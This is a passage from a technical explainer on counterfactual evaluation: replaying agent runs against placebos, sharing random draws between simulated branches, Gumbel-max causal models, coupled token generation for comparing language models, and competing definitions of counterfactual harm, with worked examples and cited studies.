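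Replay can also go wrong when an agent's tools reach outside the simulation. An agent that sends real emails will send them again in every replay, and a search of the live web may return different pages. Meng and colleagues conclude that live services and irreversible actions need to be isolated or replaced with a reproducible imitation. Li and colleagues froze a copy of the software packages their agents might install, recorded the replies to web requests and played them back. They excluded a task if a request didn't match the recording. Relying on recordings limits what an analyst can test, because a different action may lead to a request that nobody recorded.

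### Subtracting the placebo

To score a repair, Canale and Soulis give a diagnosing model a complete failed run, which averages 66 steps, and ask it for one step and one replacement action. From that step, the agent finishes the task five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is

effect = (successes with the replacement ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5).

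Here a positive effect is an improvement. The program deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement, which prevents the diagnosing model from passing instructions to the agent.

Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step of each of the 62 runs. The table compares the results with those of the highest-scoring of the 13 models.

| Action at the restored step | Successful continuations | Effect after subtracting the placebo |
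|---|---|---|
| The agent's original action, at a random step | 27.7% | −0.6 points |
| The best model's replacement | 55.8% | +51.3 points |

The −0.6 is sampling noise around zero, since both terms in that subtraction use the original action. The 27.7 percent is how often the agent recovered with nothing changed.

The placebo, which replays the original action, has to start from the same step as the replacement because its success rate depends on the step. At steps the models chose, it succeeded 19 percent of the time in the first quarter of a run and never at the final step, where the agent can no longer correct itself. At the steps chosen by the best model, it succeeded only about 4.5 percent of the time. Subtracting the placebo's 27.7 percent success rate at random steps instead would have reduced this model's effect to 28 points.

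The 95 percent interval for the best model is +40 to +63 points. The 13 models form 78 pairs, so about four pairs would look different by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, no pair differed significantly, so the results don't establish which model is best at finding repairs. The results also come from one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 runs came from the same agent.

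One run shows how comparison with a placebo can expose a harmful repair. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the refunds correctly, but its email at step 43 lacked something the task required. Nine models replaced the email, and with each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model went back to step 42 and changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed in all five continuations after that change, but succeeded in three of five with the placebo at step 42.

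Measured against the placebo, that repair has an effect of −60 points; without the comparison, it would look useless rather than harmful. Each group had only five continuations, and if three successes were distributed at random among the ten, all three would land in the same group one time in six. But the harm also has a plain explanation, because the checker requires every refund to be exact and the agent can't take back an overpayment. The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43 probably because the agent hadn't yet sent the faulty email and could write a new one.

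A separate test measured live supervision, in which a model could replace one irreversible action during a run. One of the best models at diagnosing failures after a run came last of five in this test.

### When the replay itself is faulty

Li and colleagues use replay to train a coding agent. At up to four decision points in each run, they restore the state, try a different action and let the agent finish. They train the agent using the difference between the two final results as a measure of how good the original action was. After equal training time on the same hardware, this agent fixed 41.7 percent of the bugs in a standard test set, compared with 36.7 percent for an agent trained on final results alone.

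To find out how much faulty replay matters, they corrupted the replay in a set of shorter training runs. They replaced the output at a chosen share of replayed steps with one drawn from recorded reruns. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed afterwards. An agent trained without replay fixed 33.4 percent.

| Share of replayed steps corrupted | One alternative per decision point | Average of two alternatives |
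|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| 5% | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 35.4 |

Performance fell gradually, and averaging two alternatives recovered some of the loss. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. The corruption was also close to symmetric, meaning that it pushed results up about as often as down. Averaging works well against errors of that kind. A measured effect can be written as

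measured effect = true effect + *b* + *e*,

where *e* is random error with an average of zero and *b* is an error that is the same in every replay. Averaging *n* independent replays divides the variance of *e* by *n* but leaves *b* unchanged.

Suppose every restored branch of the street simulation starts with an outdated figure for the homes' load, which adds 10 kilowatt-hours of overload. An analyst who compares the recorded night with a restored baseline will overestimate the decision's benefit by 10 kilowatt-hours. Running a thousand replays would reduce the random variation in the estimate but would not remove this error.

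Restoring both branches removes this error, because the extra 10 kilowatt-hours then appear in both results and cancel in the subtraction. Canale and Soulis do this with their placebo, and Meng and colleagues also restore the state twice. Li and colleagues compare the recorded run with a restored alternative, so this kind of error would remain in their training signal. Restoring both branches does not help when the error affects one action more than the other, as with the missing queue.

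### Replaying only a random sample of decisions

Replay takes a lot of compute. In the full training run by Li and colleagues, it used 133 of the 321 hours of chip time. An analyst with thousands of decisions to judge may be able to replay only some of them, and the choice of which ones can bias the result. For example, replaying only the nights that ended in overload would leave out the nights on which the controller's choices worked.

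Meng and colleagues solve this with a prediction and a lottery. A statistical model first predicts the effect *d* of every decision. The program then selects each decision for replay with a known probability *q*. If it replays the decision and observes an effect *D*, it corrects the prediction, and otherwise it keeps the prediction as it is:

estimate = *d* + (*S* ÷ *q*) × (*D* − *d*),

where *S* is 1 for a replayed decision and 0 for the rest. Dividing by *q* makes each replayed decision stand in for similar ones that the lottery passed over.

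Suppose the model predicts that a charging decision adds 10 kilowatt-hours of overload, but a replay would show that it adds 30. The chance of replay is one in four. If the decision isn't replayed, the estimate stays at 10. If it is, the difference of 20 is multiplied by 4 and added to the prediction, so the estimate is 10 + 4 × 20 = 90. The average is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 90 = 30, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. Neither 10 nor 90 is a good estimate for this one decision, so the method suits averages over many decisions.

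The variance of the estimate is

σ² ÷ *q* + (1 ÷ *q* − 1) × (*d* − Δ)²,

where Δ is the true average effect and σ² is the variance of *D* from one replay to the next. Better predictions shrink the second term but not the first, so they can't replace replays altogether.

The estimate is unbiased only if every decision has some chance of being selected and the log contains the probabilities that the program actually used. The analyst must also fix the predictions before seeing the replay results, because otherwise the predictions could be adjusted to fit those results, hiding the errors that the replays are meant to reveal. Every selected replay must also run to the end. If the analyst cancels the slow ones, and slow runs tend to end badly, the average will look too good.

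Meng and colleagues tested the method in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every true effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error of the predictions alone was 0.116, and correcting them with replays reduced it to 0.067. This version was more likely to replay a decision when its prediction was uncertain, its replay took little computation and it mattered more for training. Giving every decision the same chance of replay produced a slightly smaller error of 0.065, but unequal chances were better for training. An evaluator who only wants accurate effects can therefore use equal chances, which are simpler.

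The correction also depends on accurate scoring. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the verifier's labels during training, the share of questions their agent answered correctly with complete evidence fell from 36.8 to 30.2 percent on one test set.

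## Giving both branches the same random events

A restored snapshot gives both branches the same starting state, but random draws still determine when each person on the street comes home and how much power each home uses. Common random numbers give both branches the same draws for the night.

### How many runs sharing can save

For each seed, the analyst runs both branches and takes the paired difference *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is the harm in the decision branch and *Y*₀ the harm in the baseline branch. The estimated effect is the average over *M* seeds. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Averaging *M* independent pairs divides this by *M*:

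Var(mean paired difference) = (Var *Y*₁ + Var *Y*₀ − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)) ÷ *M*.

Sharing draws doesn't change how likely each outcome is within a branch, so each branch's variance and the expected effect stay the same. Only the covariance between the branches changes, from zero with independent draws to some other value.

Suppose the overload on the street has a standard deviation of 50 kilowatt-hours in each branch, and the analyst wants a standard error (the typical error of the average difference) of 2 kilowatt-hours. Each variance is 2,500, so the variance of one paired difference is 5,000 × (1 − correlation). Dividing that by 2² gives the number of pairs needed.

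| Correlation between the branches | Variance of one paired difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7,500 | 1,875 |
| 0 (independent draws) | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 125 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 13 |

A pilot of a few dozen pairs gives a rough idea of the correlation. Sharing random events makes the estimated difference between the branches more precise if the variance of the paired differences is smaller than the sum of the two branches' own variances, and less precise if it is larger.

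### When sharing draws helps and when it hurts

Sharing draws can't raise the variance if every draw pushes both branches in the same direction. For example, a draw that makes a home use more power adds to the overload whether or not the controller acts. Glasserman and Yao (1992) prove in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* that, under this condition and some technical ones, no other way of linking each draw with its counterpart in the other branch gives a lower variance.

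Sharing random draws increases the variance of the paired difference when the branches respond in opposite directions. Suppose all the drivers come home either early or late, with equal chances. If the cars charge on arrival, early arrivals cause 100 kilowatt-hours of overload and late arrivals cause none. A controller that delays every car by four hours prevents the early overload, but it makes late arrivals charge when electric heaters switch on, causing 100 kilowatt-hours of overload. With shared draws, the paired difference is always −100 or +100, so its variance is 10,000. With independent draws, the difference is zero half the time, and the variance is 5,000. An analyst who wanted only the average effect would therefore need twice as many pairs with shared draws as with independent draws to get the same precision.

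Glasserman and Yao give a similar example in which two kinds of customer share one queue. If the first kind arrive sooner, the second kind wait longer. Sharing draws may then increase the variance, especially when the analyst compares the first kind's departures in one system with the second kind's in the other. They advise checking what happens when events change order. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found the same problem in a typical inventory model, where shared draws produced a negative correlation and so a larger variance.

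In a system that develops over many steps, each new state depends on the current state as well as the random draw. Sixta and Rosenthal (2026), in *Common random number simulation as the optimal coordinatewise coupling*, study two copies of a system that start from different states. They prove that if a higher draw and a higher current state both raise the next state, giving both copies the same draws keeps the copies at least as close together, on average, as any other scheme that links only corresponding draws.

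Their counterexample is the random logistic map, in which the next state is 4β*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the current state and β is a random draw, both between 0 and 1. A higher draw always raises the next state, so sharing draws is best for one step. But raising a state that is already above one half lowers the state after it. Sixta and Rosenthal start one copy at ½ and the other at ⅛. Once the first draw exceeds one half, raising it further lowers the first copy's state at step two and raises the second copy's. They find a rearrangement of the draws that brings the copies closer together than sharing does. A system that overshoots and then corrects itself may behave the same way, so a test over one step doesn't guarantee that sharing will help over many.

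### Why the same seed is not enough

Two branches with the same seed have the same sequence of random numbers, and each draw takes the next number in the sequence. An event therefore gets the same number in both branches only if both have made equally many draws before it.

Buffalo and colleagues use a placebo vaccine to illustrate the problem. The vaccine has no effect, but the program draws one extra random number to check whether the vaccine works. The table applies this example to two people, with invented draws. An exposed person catches the disease if the draw is below 0.3, and the program then draws an incubation time. Only person 1 receives the vaccine.

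| Draw | Without the vaccine | With the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Person 1's exposure: infection | Person 1's exposure: infection, unless the vaccine works |
| 0.74 | Person 1's incubation time | Vaccine check: no protection |
| 0.15 | Person 2's exposure: infection | Person 1's incubation time |
| 0.88 | Person 2's incubation time | Person 2's exposure: no infection |

The placebo appears to protect person 2, who never received it. A working vaccine can also shift the draws. If it lowers person 1's chance of infection directly, with no separate check, and so prevents the infection, the program skips the draw for person 1's incubation time. Person 2's exposure then gets the second draw instead of the third. On the street, a controller that chose at random between two equally good charging times could likewise change when each person comes home.

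Each branch is still a correct simulation, so the average over many seeds remains right. But the misalignment reduces the covariance between the branches, and Buffalo and colleagues note that the covariance can even turn negative. The misalignment also makes it meaningless to compare the same person across branches, because that person may fare better in one branch only because they drew a different random number.

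### Separate streams and event keys

The simplest remedy is to give each process its own stream, a separate sequence of random numbers. With one stream for exposures, one for vaccine checks and one for incubation times, the placebo no longer affects person 2. Glasserman and Yao support this practice for a class of queueing systems, showing that if corresponding events use the same draws, the variance of the difference shrinks to zero as the two systems become more alike. In Wright and Ramsay's experiments, separate streams usually reduced variance the most.

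Draws within one stream can still shift to different events. If a working vaccine prevents person 1's infection, person 2's incubation time uses the first draw in the incubation stream instead of the second. Methods such as rejection sampling, which proposes values until one passes a test, cause the same problem because they use an unpredictable number of draws. Inversion avoids this by converting one draw directly into one value.

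Event-keyed random numbers remove the dependence on order altogether. A counter-based generator, such as Philox or Threefry, computes each number directly from its inputs instead of taking the next one in a sequence. Buffalo and colleagues use the seed and a label for the event as the inputs:

*U* = *g*(seed, event identity).

The label might be "exposure, person 2, day 5." The function *g* returns the same number for that label whatever the program did beforehand, and different labels give numbers that behave like independent draws. In a speed test that Buffalo and colleagues cite, Threefry was about 5 percent faster than a widely used ordinary generator, and Philox took about twice as long. Neither figure includes the time to build the labels.

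Buffalo and colleagues call the resulting property execution invariance. For a given seed, any random event that occurs in both branches gets the same draw in both, regardless of what else has happened. The property depends on well-chosen labels:

- A label must distinguish separate events. If it leaves out the day, a person gets the same exposure draw every day, which turns daily luck into lifelong susceptibility.
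- It must not include anything that the decision can change, such as the number of cases that day.
- People born during the simulation need stable names. Numbering them in order of birth fails if one branch has an extra birth, so Buffalo and colleagues build each name from the parent's name and the child's place among that parent's children.

The analyst also has to decide which events count as the same. Suppose a patient has an appointment with one nurse in the baseline branch and with another in the decision branch. If random draws are labeled by appointment, both branches use the same draw, which assumes that the model already includes every relevant difference between the nurses. Labeling draws by patient and nurse avoids that assumption, but the decision branch then gets a fresh draw, leaving no matched pair of events to compare.

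Klein and colleagues align draws differently in Starsim, their program for simulating disease. Each kind of decision has its own stream, which the program moves to a set position at every time step, and each person has a fixed place in the list of draws. Whether one person infects another depends on a number computed from both people's draws. They first computed it by adding the two draws and keeping the fractional part. This formula kept the branches aligned, but in two million small test networks it produced the outcome with no transmissions too often, so they replaced it.

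### Testing the alignment

The placebo also tests for execution invariance. The analyst gives the intervention zero effect but keeps its extra draws, then runs both branches. If the outcomes differ, some event has received a different draw. A placebo replay cannot replace this test, because it might never run the alternative action's code.

A faulty method can still pass this test, because an intervention with no effect doesn't add or remove any other events. In the vaccine example, separate streams pass, but the draws in the two branches can stop matching as soon as a working vaccine prevents an infection. Labels that include the day's case count also pass, because a placebo doesn't change that count. A stricter check is to log every random event and its draw during a real comparison, then confirm that events present in both branches got the same draw.

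Some events will occur in only one branch. If a treatment saves a woman's life, she may later have a child who doesn't exist in the baseline branch, and that child may fall ill. With event keys, the child's random draws don't disturb anyone else's. The illness has no counterpart in the baseline, but it still belongs in the total harm if it falls within the horizon and system boundary, because leaving out unmatched events would omit some of the decision's consequences. Unmatched events also add random variation that sharing draws between branches can't cancel, so the analyst still needs many seeds.

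### Savings in epidemic models

Klein and colleagues measured the savings in three simulations. They compared aligned draws with draws from one central generator that started from the same seed in both branches, so the figures show the savings from alignment beyond those from a shared seed.

| Simulated intervention | Outcome | Reduction in runs for the same standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, 10% coverage | Maternal deaths | 38-fold |
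| | Births | 14,000-fold |
| The same, 90% coverage | Maternal deaths | 3-fold |
| | Births | 1,800-fold |
| Vaccine, 5% coverage | Infections | More than 10-fold |
| Vaccine, 90% coverage | Infections | About 20% |
| Male circumcision against HIV, after 5 years | Infections averted | 24-fold |
| The same, after 20 years | Infections averted | 2.3-fold |
| The same, after 50 years | Infections averted | 1.4-fold |

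Alignment saves the most runs when the decision changes little in the simulation. The childbirth programme affects the number of births only indirectly, mainly because some of the women it saves have another child. Its two branches therefore have almost the same births, and nearly all the variation under the central generator is noise. The HIV programme eventually affects most people in the simulation, so its branches become less alike and alignment saves fewer runs. An analyst who extends the horizon to look for delayed harm will probably need more runs.

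Aligning the random draws also removed many implausible results. With the central generator, a substantial number of HIV runs had more infections when the circumcision programme continued than when it stopped. Very few did with aligned draws, and those few can be real effects within the model, because preventing one infection changes later chains of events. In the childbirth simulation, where people don't infect one another, the programme reduced maternal deaths in every run with aligned draws.

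All three simulations ran in Starsim, which Klein and colleagues designed for aligned draws. They warn that an existing model may need substantial rewriting to use aligned draws. Their most flexible method of matching sexual partners is also slow, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of people seeking a partner.

### Checking learned estimates against replay

Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark, FLARE, uses shared random draws both for a single step and for whole fires. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 actions, which combine a move with either a way of fighting the fire or no firefighting. A snapshot records the state of the fire, the agents' positions, water, timers and past observations, and the states of all the random number generators.

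For the single-step test, Moghaddasi compared the burning with and without each agent's firefighting at 32 saved moments. The difference is the agent's credit for that step. Each comparison used 256 pairs of draws.

| | Same draw in both versions | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the credit | 1 (reference) | 934 |
| Credits below zero | None | 46.9% |

In FLARE, firefighting can't increase burning within a step, so every negative credit came from luck. The 95 percent interval for the variance ratio is 675 to 1,416. Some agents had done nothing that affected the fire, and shared draws always give them a credit of exactly zero. Without those cases, the ratio was still 677. At that ratio, an evaluator using independent draws would need hundreds of times as many replays for the same precision.

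Moghaddasi then used longer replays to test critics that estimate the COMA advantage. From a saved moment, the program ran each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire under the same 16 sets of random draws. The other agents kept their original actions for the first step only.

Four critics' predictions accounted for 91 to 95 percent of the variation in the team's results. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large when Moghaddasi checked it against 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times too large against 64 replays. The ratio grew because random error inflates the replayed credits, and more replays reduce that error. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate than using any of the four critics.

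A critic can predict results well and still be this wrong because it learns only from the actions that agents took. Two critics can agree on all of those actions but disagree about one that no agent tried. The COMA advantage subtracts an average over all actions, so that disagreement changes the credit of every action. Depending on the critic, in 19 to 47 of the 64 cases all 20 actions led to the same result in each of the 16 replays, yet the critic still gave them different credits. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which have different abilities.

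These errors may help explain why agents trained on a critic's credit did no better than agents trained on the team's shared reward. Their burn scores were 27.0 percent and 26.6 percent respectively, where lower is better. Half of the agents trained on a critic's credit had stopped adapting by the end of training. When Moghaddasi removed the setting that allowed this and retrained them, the score was 27.3 percent.

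Even replay was not precise enough to rank the 20 agent actions, though it could reject a critic whose credits were many times too large. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, and the credits were about twice as large as their random error. The 95 percent interval for that ratio ran from 1.1 to 3.0, and its lower end was below the 1.4 Moghaddasi had required in advance. The large saving from shared draws was for a single step. Over a whole fire, the agents react to different situations and the branches can diverge, as in the 50-year HIV simulation.

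## What a shared seed says about a single case

A decision can lower harm on average without having prevented harm on a particular night. For the average, an analyst only needs to know how much harm occurs in each branch, because

average of (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = average of *Y*₁ − average of *Y*₀.

Each term on the right involves only one branch, so how the simulation links the two branches' random draws can't change the average effect. But it does change how many nights the decision helped and how many it harmed.

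Suppose the street's transformer overloads with probability 0.5 under either policy. Each night has a random draw *U*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the transformer overloads in the baseline branch when *U* is below 0.5. The table shows three ways to program the decision branch.

| The decision branch has an overload when | Nights helped | Nights harmed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
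| *U* is below 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A separate draw is below 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| *U* is 0.5 or more | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last row describes the controller that delays every car by four hours. It prevents an overload whenever drivers come home early and causes one whenever they come home late. A meter on the street would record overloads on half the nights in all three cases.

### Bounds on the share harmed

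Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies this problem for real experiments. Suppose half of a website's users click a button on the old page, and half of a separate group click it on the new one. The new page may have affected nobody, or it may have persuaded half the users to click and discouraged the other half from clicking.

The two probabilities still limit the possibilities. Write *p*₀ for the probability of harm under the baseline and *p*₁ for the probability under the decision. The share of cases in which only the decision leads to harm lies between

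max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) and min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

If the decision raises the rate of harm, the share of cases it harmed must be at least as large as the increase. Each case it harmed has harm under the decision and none under the baseline, so the share can't exceed either the probability of harm under the decision or the probability of no harm under the baseline. Kallus proves that these two probabilities alone can't establish a narrower range.

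Suppose a controller cuts the chance of an overload from 10 to 6 percent. The share of nights it harms is between 0 and 6 percent. The share it helps is always 4 points higher, so it is between 4 and 10 percent.

Splitting the nights into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half the nights are cold and half are mild.

| | Overload without the controller | Overload with it | Share of nights harmed |
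|---|---|---|---|
| Cold nights | 18% | 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Mild nights | 2% | 10% | 8 to 10% |
| All nights | 10% | 6% | 4 to 6% |

The controller must now have caused harm on at least 4 percent of all nights, which the overall rates didn't show. Kallus shows that data can determine the exact share of nights with harm only if, in every group that the decision affects, the outcome is certain under one of the two options.

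### What the simulator's code assumes

A simulator can show both outcomes for the same night, but its code determines how those outcomes are paired. Many simulators make an event happen when a random draw is below the event's probability. The controller cuts the overload risk from 10 to 6 percent, so a shared draw below 0.06 gives an overload in both branches. A draw from 0.06 up to 0.10 gives an overload only in the baseline branch, and a draw of 0.10 or above gives none in either.

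Buffalo and colleagues apply this rule to a vaccine and sort simulated exposures into always infected, preventable and never infected. They point out that nobody can sort exposures this way with observational data. Event-keyed random numbers give both branches the same draw for an exposure, but they don't determine how the program turns that draw into an outcome.

Under this rule, a decision that lowers an event's probability can never cause that event. The program's design therefore keeps the share harmed at its lower limit, so finding no harm in a single event is not evidence about the real world. Harm can still appear when events affect one another, as in the HIV simulations where preventing one infection changed later ones.

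### Reconstructing a recorded case

A real night has no seed to restore. To ask what would have happened under another action, an analyst needs a structural causal model, which writes each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term:

*Y* = *f*(action, *U*).

The noise *U* stands for everything that the model leaves out. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the calculation, which has three steps:

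1. Infer which values of the noise are consistent with what happened.
2. Replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

Suppose the transformer overloaded on a night without the controller, and someone asks whether the controller would have prevented it. If an overload occurs whenever *U* is below the overload probability, then *U* was below 0.10 that night. The controller would have prevented the overload if *U* was at least 0.06. Given the overload, the probability of that is 0.04 ÷ 0.10, or 40 percent.

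If the noise with the controller is independent of the noise without it, the answer is 94 percent. If the controller's overloads occur when *U* is above 0.94, the answer is 100 percent. All three models give an overload rate of 10 percent without the controller and 6 percent with it, so they fit the same data. The choice between them can matter in court. A malpractice claim, for example, requires showing that the injury would not have occurred without the doctor's error.

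Analysts often choose the 40 percent model by assuming monotonicity, which means that if an action lowers the probability of harm, it never causes harm to anyone. Oberst and Sontag call such assumptions plausible but untestable. The controller with the four-hour delay shows how monotonicity can fail, since it could slightly lower the average overload rate and still cause overloads on many nights.

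### The Gumbel-max model

Monotonicity applies to outcomes with two values, such as overload or no overload. Oberst and Sontag extend the idea to any number of outcomes. Their Gumbel-max model gives each possible outcome *s* its own noise term *G*ₛ and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log *P*(*s* | state, action) + *G*ₛ.

Each *G*ₛ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can compute from a uniform draw *U* as −log(−log *U*). With this noise, the model selects each outcome *s* with exactly probability *P*(*s*), for any set of probabilities. To change the action, the analyst keeps noise values that fit the recorded outcome and substitutes the new action's probabilities.

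The model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a recorded outcome can change to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. With two outcomes, this implies monotonicity.

Suppose the street has no overload on 60 percent of nights, a brief overload on 30 percent and a transformer failure on 10 percent. With the controller, the figures are 70, 28 and 2 percent. The Gumbel-max model then gives these chances for each kind of recorded night:

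| Recorded without the controller | No overload with it | Brief overload with it | Failure with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overload | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Brief overload | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Failure | 61% | 19% | 20% |

With independent noise, every row would be 70, 28 and 2 percent, so the controller would turn some quiet nights into failures. We can't tell from data, even from a randomized trial, which table is right, because both models predict the same frequencies under each action.

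Measuring causes better can reduce the need for this assumption. If the analyst records when drivers come home, the effect of the four-hour delay on each night follows from the arrival time, with little left to attribute to noise.

Oberst and Sontag use the model in a simulation of sepsis care to find patients whose outcomes would probably have been very different under a learned treatment policy. A doctor can then review those cases for dangerous assumptions in the policy. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for a small number of changed actions that would have improved a recorded result, and test the method on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. Both methods can help reviewers choose what to examine, but their results still depend on the Gumbel-max assumption.

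### Language models with shared noise

The same mathematics can link two language models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note that the widely used library PyTorch already draws tokens with a Gumbel-max sampler. They give two models the same noise at each position in the answer, so the models pick the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities. This coupled generation changes which answers the evaluator pairs, but each model still gives each answer as often as before.

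In one experiment, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in college computer science, with ten seeds per question. Coupled generation needed 40 percent fewer samples than independent generation to estimate the difference in accuracy with an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75 percent for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

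Coupling doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but it can change how often one model beats another. Suppose one model gives the better of two possible answers with probability *p* and a stronger model gives it with probability *q*. With independent noise, the stronger model wins with probability *q*(1 − *p*) and the weaker with probability *p*(1 − *q*). With shared noise and counterfactual stability, the stronger model wins with probability *q* − *p* and the weaker never wins.

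Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions. The win rates average over both questions and both opponents.

| | Better answer to question 1 | Better answer to question 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

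Model A ranks last with independent noise and first with shared noise. It gives the better answer most often, 70 percent of the time, so the shared-noise ranking looks more sensible here.

The change was smaller in practice, when GPT-4o judged six models' answers to 500 open-ended questions. With independent noise, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it statistically tied for first place, winning 38.6 and 38.3 percent of comparisons. With shared noise, they won 36.7 and 35.6 percent, and only the original ranked first. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that apparent advantages in existing rankings may partly reflect randomness. However, people who use two models separately get independent answers, so the independent win rate is a better guide to how often they would prefer one model's answer.

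Shared noise can also produce counterfactual text, which is what a model would have written if something earlier had been different. Corvelo Benz and colleagues build on work by Chatzi and colleagues, who change a token in a model's answer and regenerate the rest with the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar with changes inside the network. The regenerated text is again only one of several that fit the model's probabilities, because another sampler could pair the same original with a different counterfactual.

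### Splitting a gain into benefit and harm

Some decisions have the same average effect but seem ethically different because one of them injures people who would otherwise have been fine. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson developed a measure of this in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare a person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for that person, with the utility under a default action:

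benefit = average of max(0, utility under the action − utility under the default),

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action).

The expected gain over the default equals benefit minus harm. The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

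| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with the treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Benefit: patients who survive only if treated | 30% | 40% |
| Harm: patients who die only if treated | 0% | 10% |
| Net gain in survival | 30 points | 30 points |

The 10 percent figure is based on the assumption that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would have died. The death rates alone are consistent with any harm from 0 to 20 percent for either treatment.

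To make a decision-maker avoid causing harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. Any positive λ favours treatment 1. They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment's effect by only 2 percent. In their formula, each patient's unexplained variation is the same at every dose, so the result also depends on how the model links a patient's outcomes at different doses.

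Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. In the example above, a λ greater than 3 would rank leaving everyone untreated above treatment 2, even though half the patients would die without treatment. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. If a doctor withholds standard care, the default should be standard care, so withholding it can count as harm.

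Beckers and colleagues prefer to set a default level of utility and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Taking a cure as the default, they find that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients, because 20 percent die and 80 percent of those would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20 percent, because they count all of its deaths as harm. Both methods favour treatment 1, but the amount of harm depends heavily on the definition.

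The definition also has trouble when another cause would have produced the same harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had done nothing. Richens and colleagues handle this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so that only Alice's direct effect counts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that choosing which effects to count lets the analyst tailor the answer. Their own definition also lets the analyst hold some events fixed, and Richens and colleagues argue that using it can therefore lead to blaming people for deaths they couldn't have prevented.

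Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question giving this kind of harm extra weight. They see no obvious reason to value withholding a treatment from a patient it would kill differently from giving it to a patient it would save, since each seems to save one life. The extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a treatment saves 12 patients in 100 and kills 8 others. It prevents four deaths overall, but a rule with λ = 1 rejects it because 12 is less than twice 8. Richens and colleagues accept this kind of tradeoff, since a harm-averse agent gives up some expected utility to cause less harm. Running a simulation can't settle whether the tradeoff is right, because that is an ethical question.

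Researchers also dispute whether anyone needs to estimate individual harm. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl gave an example in which a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points, even though 21 percent of all men would die with the drug and live without it. They combined a trial with records of patients who chose for themselves, and argued that only counterfactual reasoning could reveal the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, split the same men by whether they would have chosen the drug. The drug lowered the death rate by 70 points among those who would have chosen it and raised the rate by 70 points among those who wouldn't. They prove that, when such data can be combined, the two approaches always agree on whether the data establish harm. This gives evaluators a good reason to look for groups that a decision makes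 worse off before relying on assumptions about individuals.

### What an evaluator may claim

One seed supports a claim about one simulated night, such as "With this seed and this program, the controller prevented the overload." The claim requires both branches to share their random events, and it depends on how the program turns random draws into outcomes. One seed doesn't show that the controller lowers risk, because another seed might give the opposite result.

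Running many seeds supports a claim about the average effect in the simulator, however the draws are linked. The evaluator may also report on how many nights the controller helped and on how many it did harm, but should describe the linking and give the bounds that follow from the two overload rates. If there are no harmed nights in the simulation but the bounds allow up to 6 percent, readers need both figures.

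A recorded real case usually supports only a range of probabilities. For the overload on the night without the controller, the evaluator could write: "The controller would have prevented this overload with a probability between 40 and 100 percent. If we assume that it never causes an overload, the probability is 40 percent." The range is valid only if the two overload rates are known and apply to that night. Uncertainty about either rate would widen it.

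## Counting the cases helped, harmed and left unchanged

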